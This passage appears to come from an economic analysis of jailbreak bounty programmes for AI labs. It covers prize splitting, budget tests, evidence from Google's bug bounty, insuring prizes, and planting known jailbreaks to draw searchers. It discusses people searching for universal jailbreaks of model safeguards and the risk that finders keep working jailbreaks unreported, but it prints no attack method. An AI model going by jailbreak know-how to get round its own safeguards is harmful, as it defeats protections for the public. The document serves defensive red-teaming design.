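An organiser with a fixed prize fund could give all of it to one finder or keep some back for a second and third. In the model, a single prize always produces the highest chance of success. A person who finds the jailbreak can win the first prize even if nobody else finds it, but the second prize is available only if somebody else does. Moving money into the second prize therefore makes searching less attractive when few people are looking, which is when the organiser most needs another searcher.

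Maximising the chance of success does not always give the organiser the best value. In an example from Gersbach and colleagues, scaled up here to dollars, a find is worth $200,000 to the organiser and the prize fund is $100,000. The organiser invites two people, each certain to find the jailbreak if they search. Each person's cost of searching is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $100,000.

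- With a single prize of $100,000, success has a probability of 89%, the expected payout is about $88,900, and the organiser comes out about $88,900 ahead on average.
- With prizes of $75,000 and $25,000, success has a probability of 84%, but the expected payout falls to $72,000 and the organiser comes out $96,000 ahead.

Splitting the $100,000 fund helps here only because the fund is too large. An organiser who could also choose the size of the prize could offer about $85,700 to a single winner and do just as well as with two prizes. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that such an organiser never needs more than one prize. The next section, on budgets, covers how much participation an organiser should want.

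*Crowdsearch* considers only whether people enter, so its result does not settle how to motivate people who decide how long to keep searching. It also assumes that a searcher who finds the jailbreak can profit from it only by reporting it. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in Management Science, lets people choose between reporting a flaw and exploiting it. In its model, adding participants who would never have attacked always makes the system safer, because they compete with the attackers to find the flaw first. But the company has to pay them when they win, and it can end up worse off. In some cases, its best response to a larger crowd is to lower the reward. A lab could cite this to argue for a smaller prize, although a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon harms many people besides the lab.

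### What happened when Google raised its rewards

No lab has published data showing how the number of jailbreak searchers responds to the prize. The best recent evidence comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty, which had hardly changed since 2013. The top reward for a flaw in its most sensitive products went from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research study, examined what followed.

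They counted 957 distinct bugs that 487 researchers reported to the programme between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes, covering abuse and open-source software, whose advertised rewards stayed the same. Those two programmes received 367 bugs from 199 researchers.

After the increase, the main programme received about 37% more bugs a month (48.3, up from 35.4), while the comparison programmes received 11% more. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between the months before and after July 2024 (p = 0.007), but that does not show that the higher rewards caused it. Wang and colleagues also tested for a sudden jump that month and for a change of trend from then on, and neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.095 and p = 0.090).

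The higher rewards may still have affected the total, since bugs can take months to find and the study covers only six months after the increase. But the main figures include bugs from a separate bounty that Google launched for its Cloud products in October 2024, with similar rewards and its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues left out everything related to Cloud, the total no longer rose, although the number of high-value bugs still did.

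Economists measure this kind of response with elasticity, the percentage change in what people supply divided by the percentage change in what they are paid. Google's average payment per bug rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, while the number of bugs reported rose by 37%. Dividing 37 by 177 gives an elasticity of about 0.21. At that rate, doubling the payment per bug would bring in about 20% more reports.

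The response was much larger for some kinds of bug. The table also covers top-tier bugs (those affecting Google's most sensitive products), high-merit reports (those reviewers marked as exceptionally good), and bugs that reviewers rated as high or critical in severity. Two of the estimates differ between versions of the study.

| Kind of bug | Elasticity, latest version | Elasticity, earlier version (95% interval) |
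|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 0.206 | 0.206 (0.088 to 0.451) |
| Top tier | 7.24 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.34 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| High severity | 0.24 | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65) |

The top-tier interval is so wide because there were few such bugs. The monthly averages imply six in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. Even so, the evidence that the rewards made a difference is strongest for these bugs. In the earlier version, the tests for a jump and for a change of trend were both significant for top-tier bugs. For high-merit reports only the change of trend was significant, and for high-severity bugs neither was.

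All these elasticities are based on what Google paid, which depends on the bugs people found as well as the advertised rates. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though the rates had not changed. An organiser therefore cannot use the table to forecast the effect of changing its advertised prize.

The low figure for all bugs agrees with earlier work on HackerOne, whose clients include many smaller companies. *Hacking for Good*, an early version of that research, estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median. Sridhar and Ng (2021) published a later version, *Hacking for good*. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that Sridhar and Ng took the weak response as a sign that security researchers care mainly about things other than money. Google's results suggest that this may be truer of routine bugs than of the most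 valuable ones.

### More searchers or better ones

In the basic model, a larger prize can improve the chance of success only by persuading more people to search, and each new searcher is as likely to succeed as the last. But at Google, the number of people sending the programme their first report did not rise noticeably in the six months after the prize increase, and the number of newcomers who found at least one bug grew only a little. Wang and colleagues found that the newcomers nevertheless included a small, highly productive group, and that newcomers accounted for a larger share of the bugs than in earlier six-month periods.

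Existing participants changed what they looked for. They found more top-tier and high-merit bugs than before, but fewer bugs in total, which is normal as participants gradually leave. Across the whole programme, the share of bugs in the second-lowest tier fell by about half.

An extension of *Crowdsearch* can explain the productive newcomers. When people differ in skill as well as in cost, those more likely to succeed have a higher cutoff. Suppose an expert has a 40% chance of finding a flaw and a beginner has a 2% chance. Ignoring rivals, raising the prize by $70,000 adds $28,000 to the expert's expected winnings and $1,400 to the beginner's. The expert might turn down other work for that, but the beginner has little reason to change plans. A higher prize could therefore attract a few highly skilled people and hardly anyone else.

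The basic model can't easily account for the change in what existing participants looked for, because it has only one target and one level of effort. Oyama and colleagues use a similar entry condition, in which experts join until the expected gain just covers the cost of taking part, but they also let people choose how hard to search. In their model, raising that cost drives some experts away and makes the rest work harder, although total effort still falls. Counting participants would therefore overstate the loss of effort, and could also miss a gain if a higher prize led the same people to put in more hours.

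The Google data also leave out people who searched, found nothing and never sent a report. The model counts them as searchers, and for a hard target they would be most of the crowd. A flat number of first reports is therefore some evidence against a large increase in new searchers, but it can't rule one out. The number of finds may also rise only slightly even when many people join. When the prize doubled in the unlimited-crowd example, the expected number of searchers rose by 146%, but the chance of success rose by only 23% because it was already high.

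More new researchers joined Google's programme in 2025. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether this was a delayed response to the rewards or whether AI tools had made it easier to start looking for bugs. Top-tier and high-merit finds seemed to decline later that year, possibly because people had already found the easier ones.

The top-tier elasticity of 7.24 is probably too high for a jailbreak bounty. Google already had hundreds of people looking for bugs in its products, and some could move to better-paid targets without leaving the programme. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks has no lesser targets for people to move from, so it has to draw them away from other work or get more hours from those already searching. A lab setting its prize should find out what the few people most likely to succeed could earn elsewhere, and make a separate estimate for everyone else.

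## Testing whether the bounty budget is too small

A bounty budget is too small only if it keeps out searchers the organiser would gladly have paid for. A bounty that attracts few searchers may still be large enough, because each extra searcher adds to what the organiser expects to pay, and once enough capable people are looking, one more barely improves the chance of success. Gersbach and colleagues turned this into a formal test in a 2024 paper to show when planting a bug would help. Applying it to jailbreaks requires some rough estimates.

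The test has three steps:

1. Find how many searchers the organiser would choose if it could promise any sum it liked.
2. Find how many it can attract by putting its whole promised budget, B, into prizes for new jailbreaks.
3. Compare the two. If the first number is larger, the budget is binding.

The first step requires the organiser's expected payout. In the entry model from the previous section, each searcher expects to win an amount equal to the cutoff cost, so the expected payout is the expected number of searchers times the cutoff. The organiser's average gain is the value of a find times the chance of one, minus that payout.

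### Two invited searchers

Gersbach and colleagues work through a case with two searchers, whose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A new jailbreak exists with probability m = 1/2, each searcher finds it with probability q = 1/2, and it is worth w = 2 to the organiser. We can read a cost or value of 1 as $100,000.

Suppose each person searches only if their cost is at most ĉ, which happens with probability ĉ. If the jailbreak exists, somebody finds it with probability 1 − (1 − ĉ/2)², or ĉ − ĉ²/4. Since w times m is 1, this is also the search's average value to the organiser. The expected payout is 2ĉ × ĉ, which leaves a gain of ĉ − (9/4)ĉ². The gain is highest when ĉ is 2/9, so the organiser would like anyone with a cost below about $22,200 to search.

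In the second step, the organiser offers all of B as a single prize. If the jailbreak exists, a searcher wins with probability 1/2 − ĉ/8, accounting for competition from the rival. The cutoff therefore satisfies ĉ = (B/2)(1/2 − ĉ/8), which gives ĉ = 1/(4/B + 1/4).

This cutoff is below 2/9 whenever B is below 16/17, or about $94,100. If the organiser can promise only $50,000, it reaches a cutoff of about $12,100, and its average gain falls from $11,100 to $8,800.

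### A large crowd

In a very large crowd, everyone who searches has a cost close to the lowest one, c. If κ people search on average, the organiser's gain is wm(1 − e^(−qκ)) − κc. One more searcher adds wmq × e^(−qκ) in value and c in expected payout. The organiser should stop where these are equal, which gives

κ = ln(wmq/c)/q.

If wmq is less than c, even the first searcher costs more than their search is worth, so the organiser shouldn't run the bounty.

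That many searchers will take part only if their expected winnings cover their costs, so the prize times m(1 − e^(−qκ)) must equal κc. The smallest budget that isn't binding is therefore κc/(m(1 − e^(−qκ))).

An invented lab values a new universal jailbreak at $2,000,000 and thinks there is an even chance that one exists. Each searcher would find it with probability 0.05, and the cheapest searcher's cost is $5,000. The first searcher is worth $50,000 to the lab on average, ten times that cost. The lab therefore wants ln(10)/0.05, or about 46, searchers. If a jailbreak exists, they would find it 90% of the time. The lab would need to offer a prize of about $512,000 to attract them.

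OpenAI now pays at most $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. That prize would be worth $50,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 = $1,250 to a searcher with no rivals, which is less than the $5,000 they would give up by searching. The prize has to exceed $200,000 before anyone would search for the money alone.

| Promised budget, all offered as one prize | Expected searchers | Chance that somebody finds a new jailbreak | Expected payout | Lab's average gain |
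|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 or less | 0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| $250,000 | 9 | 19% | $46,000 | $325,000 |
| $300,000 | 17 | 29% | $87,000 | $495,000 |
| $400,000 | 32 | 40% | $159,000 | $637,000 |
| $512,000 | 46 | 45% | $230,000 | $670,000 |
| $600,000 | 56 | 47% | $282,000 | $658,000 |

A budget of $400,000 is binding, but the lab loses only about 5% of its potential gain, whereas with $250,000 it loses half. An organiser whose budget is binding should work out how large the loss is before trying an elaborate remedy.

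The large-crowd formula is optimistic because it assumes an endless supply of capable people whose search costs are about $5,000 each. If the lab invited 100 people with costs spread evenly from $5,000 to $45,000, it would have to attract some with costs of up to about $12,400. It would then want only 19 searchers, and would have to promise about $761,000 to get them.

When there may be several kinds of new jailbreak, the first step counts the value of all of them. In the second step, Gersbach and colleagues put the whole budget on whichever kind attracts the most searchers. That is doubtful for jailbreaks, because someone paid only for answers about biology has little reason to try anything else.

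### Promised money and expected payout

The lab must be able to pay the full $512,000, but it pays only if a jailbreak exists and somebody finds it, which happens 45% of the time. Its expected payout is therefore about $230,000, or 46 searchers at $5,000 each. The difference is proportionally larger in the two-searcher case, where the lab promises $94,100 but pays about $9,900 on average.

The cap in the model applies to the amount promised, but a real cap may apply to average spending instead. Suppose two labs each say they have $250,000 for jailbreaks. The first lab's bounty team can promise no more than that, so it attracts nine searchers. The second lab runs many such programmes and only has to keep its average spending on each below $250,000, so it can offer $512,000 and attract 46 searchers. Anyone running the test should therefore ask the finance department which limit applies.

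A tournament with a guaranteed pool pays the same total however many jailbreaks are found. If a bounty pays for every distinct jailbreak, its rules need to set a maximum. For example, a proposal on Goverland to match the bounties of cryptocurrency projects capped total payouts at $600,000.

### When an organiser faces a cap

The law may limit how much prize money public bodies can promise. American federal agencies must have the prize money available before they announce a contest, and awards above $1 million need the approval of the agency's head, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3719*. Guidance from OMB, the White House budget office, accepts either money that Congress has appropriated or a written commitment from a private source. An agency running a jailbreak bounty therefore could not promise $512,000 without having the full amount available, even if it would probably pay less.

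Small organisers have to limit their bounties because a large payout could threaten their survival. Immunefi, which hosts bounties for cryptocurrency projects, says some projects offer too little, or run no bounty at all, because one large payment could disrupt their operations. It also says that larger rewards bring up to four times as much engagement from researchers overall and 13 times as much from elite researchers. Immunefi had reason to stress both points because it was advertising insurance-like cover for bounties at the time, but Google's data also showed the strongest response for the most valuable bugs.

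A large AI company could afford $512,000. If it has a cap, it probably set the cap itself, perhaps as a limit on what one manager may approve or a policy against paying more for a jailbreak than for the worst software flaw. Keeping the money in reserve for a year would cost about $26,000 if the company could otherwise earn 5% on it, which is small compared with an average gain of $670,000. The company should try to get the limit raised before it considers planting jailbreaks.

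### Insuring the prize

An organiser can also pay an insurer to cover the bounties it promises. Tokio Marine HCC's *Prize Indemnity* advertises cover that lets companies offer awards "typically beyond their budget". The best-known example is the X Prize, which offered $10 million to the first private team to fly three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. According to Marginal Revolution's *Funding the X-Prize* (2007), the prize's funders paid a premium to an insurance company, which consulted experts at Boeing and McDonnell Douglas before setting the price. The experts thought a win was basically impossible within any reasonable time, but a team won in October 2004.

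An organiser that insures the prize has to pay a premium even if nobody wins. An insurer that priced the $512,000 prize correctly would charge more than $230,000, its average payout given a 45% chance of a winner. SuperMoney's *Prize Indemnity Insurance* gives typical premiums as 3% to 15% of the prize, which here would be $15,000 to $77,000, but those rates make sense for prizes that the insurer rarely has to pay. Insurance therefore suits an organiser that can spend a quarter of a million dollars but is not allowed to promise half a million, and doesn't help one that has only $50,000.

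The closest existing product, Nexus Mutual's *Bug Bounty Cover*, is for cryptocurrency bounties and pays up to 80% of the reward for a critical bug. At that maximum, the organiser of a $512,000 bounty would pay about $102,000. In April 2025 Nexus Mutual's backing allowed a project called Usual to offer $16 million, the largest bounty until then, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Nexus Mutual Powers World-Record $16M Bug Bounty from Usual on Sherlock* (2025).

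Cover of this kind can tempt an organiser to exaggerate a bug's severity. Suppose a project pays $100,000 for a critical bug and up to $40,000 for a high-severity one, and its cover reimburses 80% of the first reward and none of the second. The project itself then pays only $20,000 for a critical bug, so it could save money by calling a $40,000 high-severity bug critical. Nexus Mutual's terms prevent this by making the project bear at least 110% of its top high-severity reward, or $44,000 here.

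A jailbreak prize would be harder to insure:

- The lab usually decides for itself whether a jailbreak qualifies. An insurer would want an independent judge, who would have to see the dangerous answers.
- To set its price, Nexus Mutual reviewed Immunefi's entire history of payouts. Jailbreak bounties have a much shorter record, and the safeguards change from one to the next.
- Insurers tend to prefer games of chance to contests of skill, according to Insurance Business' *What is prize indemnity insurance?*.

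Even a good insurance policy may not satisfy a rule that the reward money be held in advance. Under Immunefi's terms, the organiser still owes the full reward if the insurance fails to pay.

### People who search for other reasons

In real programmes, people do search for small prizes, contrary to the prediction that nobody will. With the odds in the example, the top award of $15,000 in Anthropic's first invited round would be worth $375 to a searcher on average, yet about 183 people actively took part. Partial awards improved their chances of winning something, but the round still paid only about $20 an hour, so some participants presumably had motives besides money.

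The X Prize is a more extreme case. In *Prepared Statement by Peter Diamandis at a House Science Committee Hearing*, Diamandis (2004) said that 26 teams had spent more than $50 million competing for the $10 million prize, whereas in the entry model searchers as a group never spend more than they expect to win. Diamandis, who had proposed the prize, attributed its success to clear rules, the romance of the goal, and a potential billion-dollar market in space tourism. Jailbreaks have no comparable market that a lab would want to encourage.

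The model can allow for such motives by subtracting their value from the search cost. For instance, a one-in-fifty chance of a job worth an extra $100,000 is worth $2,000, more than the $1,250 a searcher could expect from the $50,000 prize. If a job, reputation and curiosity were together worth $4,000 to the searchers with the lowest costs, their net cost would fall from $5,000 to $1,000, and a $50,000 prize would attract about nine of them.

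The budget would still be binding, because at a net cost of $1,000 the lab would want about 78 searchers and would have to promise about $160,000 to get them. An organiser therefore can't conclude from a good turnout that it is offering enough. A lab that chose $50,000 with no cap on its budget would be acting as if a new universal jailbreak were worth only about $64,000 to it.

Non-cash rewards are attractive because they use none of the promised budget. In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach and colleagues suggest certificates of success that help holders get into future programmes. They also show that if the lowest net cost falls to zero, the best prize for a very large crowd also shrinks towards zero.

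Wang and colleagues give a reason not to rely on people who search for pleasure. They divide participants in Google's bounty program into professionals, who earn much of their income from finding bugs, and a larger group who search as a hobby or come across bugs while using a product. The larger group needs enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying more than that hardly changes what they do. Few people will stumble on a universal jailbreak of a well-guarded model while using it for something else, so a lab that wants one probably depends on professionals, who respond to money, and a few very committed hobbyists.

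### Estimating the inputs

The budget the lab needs also equals w × ln(x)/(x − 1), where x is wmq/c. This adapts a formula in *Crowdsearch* for the best prize when the target is certain to exist. The table changes one input of the example at a time and keeps the search cost at $5,000. A later section recalculates the budget for when AI models lower that cost.

| Change to the example | Searchers wanted | Promised budget needed | Expected payout |
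|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | $512,000 | $230,000 |
| w = $1,000,000 | 32 | $402,000 | $161,000 |
| w = $4,000,000 | 60 | $631,000 | $300,000 |
| m = 0.1 | 14 | $1,386,000 | $69,000 |
| m = 1 | 60 | $315,000 | $300,000 |
| q = 0.01 | 69 | $1,386,000 | $347,000 |
| q = 0.1 | 30 | $315,000 | $150,000 |

Better safeguards make the budget problem worse. If the chance that a jailbreak exists falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the lab wants fewer than a third as many searchers, but it has to promise nearly three times as much to get them. Its expected payout falls to $69,000, yet it may still need to promise well over a million dollars.

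The value of a find, w, is the hardest input to estimate because it depends on harm that may never happen. But the budget isn't very sensitive to w. Quadrupling it from $1 million to $4 million raises the required promise by a little over half.

The other two inputs matter more, but they affect the required budget only through their product, mq, which is the chance that one searcher working alone would find a new universal jailbreak. A lab can ask experienced testers to estimate this chance directly, without separating the odds that a jailbreak exists from the odds of finding it. The lab needs q separately only to work out how many searchers it wants.

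Past results are of limited help because the meaning of an empty round depends on how likely each searcher was to find an existing jailbreak. If each of 183 searchers had a 5% chance, the probability that all of them would miss it is less than 1 in 10,000, so an empty round would almost prove that there was none. If each had a 1% chance, they would all miss it 16% of the time. Both calculations rely on the model's doubtful assumption that searchers fail independently.

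Searchers may also judge the odds differently from the lab. If the lab believes m is 0.5 but searchers have read about earlier failures and think it is 0.1, the lab would have to promise about $2.6 million to attract 46 of them, which is more than the jailbreak is worth.

A lab can sometimes use the test without precise estimates. If it can promise at most $300,000, its budget is too small in every row of the table, while $1.4 million is enough for all of them. Between those amounts, the answer depends mostly on mq, so the lab should work on that estimate first.

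## Deciding whether to plant a jailbreak and how to split the prize money

A lab with a binding budget can attract more searchers by planting a jailbreak and moving some of the prize money to it. A dollar offered for the planted jailbreak attracts more searchers than a dollar offered for a new one, because the planted jailbreak certainly exists and the lab can make it easier to find. Taken literally, though, the theory can imply that a lab should offer nothing for new jailbreaks, even though those are the ones it wants. The right split also depends on what searchers do after they find a jailbreak.

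### Adding a planted jailbreak to the model

Let v be the prize for a new jailbreak and vₐ the prize for the planted one. The planted jailbreak's findability, qₐ, is the chance that a person who searches finds it. As before, F is the probability that an invited person searches, so the probability that at least one of n people finds a jailbreak of findability q is P(q) = 1 − (1 − qF)^n. The cutoff cost ĉ now satisfies

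nF × ĉ = v × m × P(q) + vₐ × P(qₐ).

The right-hand side is the expected payout. The planted jailbreak's term has no m because that jailbreak certainly exists. The left-hand side is the expected number of searchers times the cutoff.

The lab's average gain is therefore wmP(q) − nFĉ, which includes neither prize. Two ways of dividing the money that produce the same cutoff therefore give the lab the same average gain. Gersbach and colleagues use this fact to prove three results about planted bugs in software.

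A lab with a limited budget needs to plant only one jailbreak. Suppose it has planted two, and somebody will find the harder one with probability 0.2 and the easier one with probability 0.6. The harder one carries a prize of $30,000, so it adds $6,000 to the searchers' total expected winnings. The lab could remove it and add $10,000 to the prize for the easier one, which also adds $6,000. The same people would search, and the lab would have promised $20,000 less. In general, if P(q) is the probability that somebody finds a jailbreak with findability q, removing a jailbreak with prize v₂ and findability q₂ means raising the other prize by v₂ × P(q₂)/P(q₁). This increase is never more than v₂ if the remaining jailbreak is at least as easy to find. A lab might still want a second jailbreak as a spare in case the first leaks, but adding it would not attract more searchers for the same budget.

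The lab reaches its highest possible cutoff, and so attracts the most searchers, by putting the whole budget on a planted jailbreak that every searcher finds. Each dollar promised for the planted jailbreak adds P(qₐ) dollars to what searchers expect to win, and P(qₐ) is highest when every searcher finds it (qₐ = 1). A dollar promised for a new jailbreak adds only mP(q) dollars.

Planting a jailbreak helps only when the budget is binding. With unlimited money, the lab would choose a cutoff of c*. With its actual budget, the highest cutoff it can reach is c₀ without planting and cₐ with planting. For many common distributions of search costs, the lab's gain rises until the cutoff reaches c* and falls after that.

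- If c* is at or below c₀, the lab can already get the number of searchers it wants. Planting could only reproduce that result or make it worse.
- If c* is above c₀, the best the lab can do without planting is c₀. Planting lets it reach c* or cₐ, whichever is lower, and both are higher than c₀. The only exception is when a new jailbreak is certain to exist and every searcher is certain to find it, because planting then offers searchers nothing better.

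The same argument works for a very large crowd, with the expected number of searchers in place of the cutoff.

Gersbach and colleagues add that planting is beneficial when the organiser values finds highly, when real flaws are likely to exist, or when the budget is low. A likelier flaw makes planting more valuable if the budget is too small without it, but also makes the budget slightly less likely to be too small. In their case with two searchers and $50,000 to promise, the benefit of planting is about $2,300 if the flaw has an even chance of existing and $6,800 if it certainly exists. The budget that is enough without planting falls from $94,100 to $88,900 between the same two cases.

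### The two-searcher case with a planted jailbreak

In that case, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (where 1 is $100,000), m and q are both one half, and w is 2. A lab that can promise B = 1/2, or $50,000, reaches a cutoff of 4/33 without planting a jailbreak, which is below the 2/9 it would prefer.

Suppose it plants a jailbreak that every searcher finds. At a cutoff of 2/9, a searcher would win the prize for an existing new jailbreak with probability 1/2 − (2/9)/8 = 17/36. Allowing for the even chance that there is no such jailbreak, this becomes 17/72. The searcher would win the planted prize with probability 1 − (2/9)/2 = 8/9. Winnings must equal the cutoff, and the two prizes must add up to the budget:

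(17/72)v + (8/9)vₐ = 2/9 and v + vₐ = 1/2.

The solution is v = 16/47 and vₐ = 15/94, or about $34,000 for the new jailbreak and $16,000 for the planted one. Gersbach and colleagues print 4/14 and 3/14 instead. Those prizes also add up to one half, but they do not solve the paper's equation. They give a cutoff of 16/63, or about $25,400, instead of the intended $22,200. The error would lower the lab's gain only slightly, from 0.111 to 0.109, and it does not affect the theorems.

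| | Whole budget on the new jailbreak | Budget split with a planted jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for a new jailbreak | 0.50 ($50,000) | 0.34 ($34,000) |
| Prize for the planted jailbreak | None | 0.16 ($16,000) |
| What a searcher expects to win | 0.121 ($12,100) | 0.222 ($22,200) |
| Chance that somebody finds an existing new jailbreak | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| Expected payout | 0.029 ($2,900) | 0.099 ($9,900) |
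| Lab's average gain | 0.088 ($8,800) | 0.111 ($11,100) |

Planting a jailbreak lowers the prize for a new one by about a third, but raises a searcher's expected gain from searching by more than 80%. Because more people search, the chance that somebody finds a new jailbreak, if one exists, rises from 11.8% to 21.0%. Only this last result depends on the assumption that people are just as good at finding the new jailbreak when there is also a planted one to look for.

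The lab's expected payout more than triples to $9,900, and about $6,300 of that goes to people who report a jailbreak it already knew about. The extra searching is worth about $9,200 to the lab and costs it about $6,900, for a net gain of $2,300.

That margin would disappear if the planted jailbreak distracted searchers enough to lower each one's chance of finding the new jailbreak from 50% to 44%, even after the lab adjusted its prizes. The lab can also attract too many people. If it put all $50,000 on the planted jailbreak, the cutoff would rise to $40,000 and the chance of finding a new jailbreak, if one exists, would rise to 36%. But the lab's average gain would fall to $4,000, less than half of what it gets without planting.

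### What planting saves in the large-crowd example

In the running example, the lab wants 46 searchers and would have to promise $512,000 for a new jailbreak to attract them. Those 46 people give up $5,000 each, or about $230,000 in total. With that many searchers, somebody is practically certain to find a planted jailbreak of findability 1, so a planted prize of $230,000 would just cover their costs. Planting therefore cuts the prize the lab has to promise from $512,000 to about $230,000.

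Planting a jailbreak does not change the expected payout. The lab pays $230,000 almost every time, instead of having a 45% chance of paying $512,000. A lab that can easily promise $512,000 therefore gains nothing from planting, and it would have to build the planted jailbreak.

Planting makes far more difference to labs with small budgets. The table compares the lab's average gain from its best use of each budget.

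| Promised budget | Lab's average gain without planting | Lab's average gain with planting |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | $343,000 |
| $100,000 | $0 | $532,000 |
| $200,000 | $0 | $665,000 |
| $250,000 | $325,000 | $670,000 |
| $400,000 | $637,000 | $670,000 |
| $512,000 | $670,000 | $670,000 |

With $250,000, the benefit of planting is also much harder to wipe out than in the two-searcher case. Each searcher's chance of finding the new jailbreak could fall from 5% to just under 2% before planting left the lab worse off. With $400,000, the lab has only $33,000 to gain from planting, so a small distraction would wipe out the benefit.

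The planted jailbreak does not have to be very easy to find. If the lab's only prize is $50,000 for finding it, about 10 people search when each is certain to find it, 9.9 when each has a one-in-two chance, and 8 when each has a one-in-five chance. Somebody in a group that size will probably find it, so the total that searchers expect to win falls only slightly. But if each searcher's chance is one in ten or less, nobody searches, because even a person with no rivals would expect to win no more than $5,000.

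### Dividing $50,000

In the model, a lab that can promise only $50,000 does best with an extreme split of the prize money. The table assumes that everyone who searches finds the planted jailbreak.

| Prize for a new jailbreak | Prize for the planted jailbreak | Expected searchers | Chance that somebody finds an existing new jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | 0 | 0% |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | 2.2 | 10% |
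| $25,000 | $25,000 | 5.6 | 24% |
| $10,000 | $40,000 | 8.3 | 34% |
| $0 | $50,000 | 10.0 | 39% |

Every dollar moved to the planted jailbreak brings in more searchers. In the last row, about ten people search and somebody finds an existing new jailbreak with probability 0.39, but whoever finds it gets nothing. This is not a problem under the model's assumption that people report whatever they find.

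### Will people report a jailbreak that pays nothing?

In the model of *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, someone who finds a flaw reports it only if the reward is at least as large as what they could gain by misusing it, so with a reward of zero, only people with nothing to gain from misuse would report. The paper mentions researchers who, frustrated by low rewards, published their discoveries or sold them to brokers. It also describes Uber paying $100,000, ten times the highest reward in its public bounty, to a hacker who was extorting the company over a flaw.

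Some people report bugs without being paid. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, ran two surveys of people who look for software bugs and interviewed 24 of them. One interviewee reported bugs regardless of payment, wanting only to "make companies secure". But two said they might keep quiet about a potential bug to avoid an argument over whether it was within the programme's rules, and another said that exploiting bugs becomes more attractive after a frustrating dispute. In the larger survey, money ranked as the most important benefit of bug hunting, while reputation and gifts ranked last.

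In the $50,000 example, offering the whole $50,000 for the planted jailbreak beats an even split only if at least 56% of the people who find a new jailbreak would report it unpaid. This assumes that all of them would report it for $25,000. A lab should probably require a higher percentage, because an unreported jailbreak is worse than an undiscovered one. It leaves someone with a working technique that the lab's own programme encouraged them to develop.

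If searchers couldn't tell a planted jailbreak from a new one, they would have a reason to report whatever they found. Suppose half of all searchers would find the planted jailbreak and one in forty would find a new one, allowing for the chance that none exists. Someone who found a jailbreak should then think there is about a 95% chance that it is the planted one, and would report it for the likely prize even if the lab paid nothing for new ones. But this would stop working once people learned that someone had claimed the planted prize. The lab would also have to tell anyone who reported a real weakness that it was not the jailbreak the prize was for.

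If a lab offers equal prizes for planted and new jailbreaks, it can pay for any qualifying jailbreak promptly without revealing which kind it was, and the finder has no reason to hold a new one back. In the large-crowd example, the lab could attract its 46 searchers by offering about $159,000 for each kind. It would have to promise $318,000 in total, compared with $230,000 if it paid only for the planted one, but its expected payout would still be $230,000. An equal split is therefore a sensible starting point for any lab that can afford the larger promise.

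If the lab can promise $400,000, equal prizes of $200,000 would attract more people than it wants. It could offer smaller prizes, or keep them high and plant a jailbreak only some of the time. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) found in *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* that planting a bug only with some probability may be the best way to limit payouts. Here, planting a jailbreak with a 70% probability, announced in advance, would attract the right number of people. This uses more of the promised budget than smaller prizes would, so it makes sense only if the lab has a reason to keep the prize for new jailbreaks high. It also makes searchers less sure that there is something to find.

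### Will people stop once they find the planted one?

Someone who has found the planted jailbreak has little financial reason to keep searching. With $25,000 on each kind, a full search for the new one is worth at most $25,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 = $625 to them, and less if they have rivals. If the lab has put all the prize money on the planted jailbreak, searching further is worth nothing. This problem doesn't arise in the model because search there is a single yes-or-no decision.

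*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of software bounties, describes how each further bug in a programme is harder for the same person to find, which gives people a reason to move on. Gersbach and colleagues suggest planting a bug to renew interest in an ageing programme, but if people leave as soon as they find the planted bug, the renewed interest would mainly be in that bug.

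A planted jailbreak that is easy to find can shorten each person's search without reducing the total amount of searching. If it takes only $500 of work to find, a $50,000 prize could attract about 100 people who each do $500 of work, instead of ten who each do $5,000. At $50 an hour, each person would search for 10 hours instead of 100. Successful searchers in Anthropic's bounty averaged at least 27 hours, so people who stopped after 10 would probably have missed most of the universal jailbreaks found in that bounty.

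This changes how a lab should interpret the theorem about the easiest planted bug. A findability of 1 should mean that everyone finds the jailbreak by the end of a serious search, not on the first afternoon. Ideally, finding it would take about the same time and methods as finding the kind of new jailbreak the lab is worried about.

Making planted jailbreaks indistinguishable from others does less to keep people searching than to get them to report what they find. Someone who has found one jailbreak and can't tell which kind it is still has a small chance of winning the planted prize. With the same odds as before and a $25,000 prize for each kind, this chance raises the value of another full search from $625 to at most about $1,200. That might persuade someone to search for another day or two, but not to start over.

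Radiologists have a similar problem, since finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss a second. The traditional explanation was that they felt satisfied and stopped looking. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews five decades of research and finds that stopping early is only part of the explanation. In one early test, radiologists spent as long on images with several abnormalities as on images with one. Some later experiments supported the traditional explanation, finding that people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first, and that people who stopped sooner missed more. Other experiments found that people were less likely to miss a second target if it resembled the first.

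These tasks take seconds or minutes and nobody is competing for a prize, so they are only a rough guide to a search that lasts for weeks. They do suggest two easy precautions: the lab can tell searchers plainly that there may be other jailbreaks and that it will pay for them, and it can make the planted jailbreak resemble the ones it hopes they will find.

Raising people's expectations can also make them see things that aren't there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes experiments that added fake targets to a simulated screening task. In one, participants found more of the targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to a rate too high for real cancer screening. A lab that promises searchers there is something to find should expect more reports of jailbreaks that don't work.

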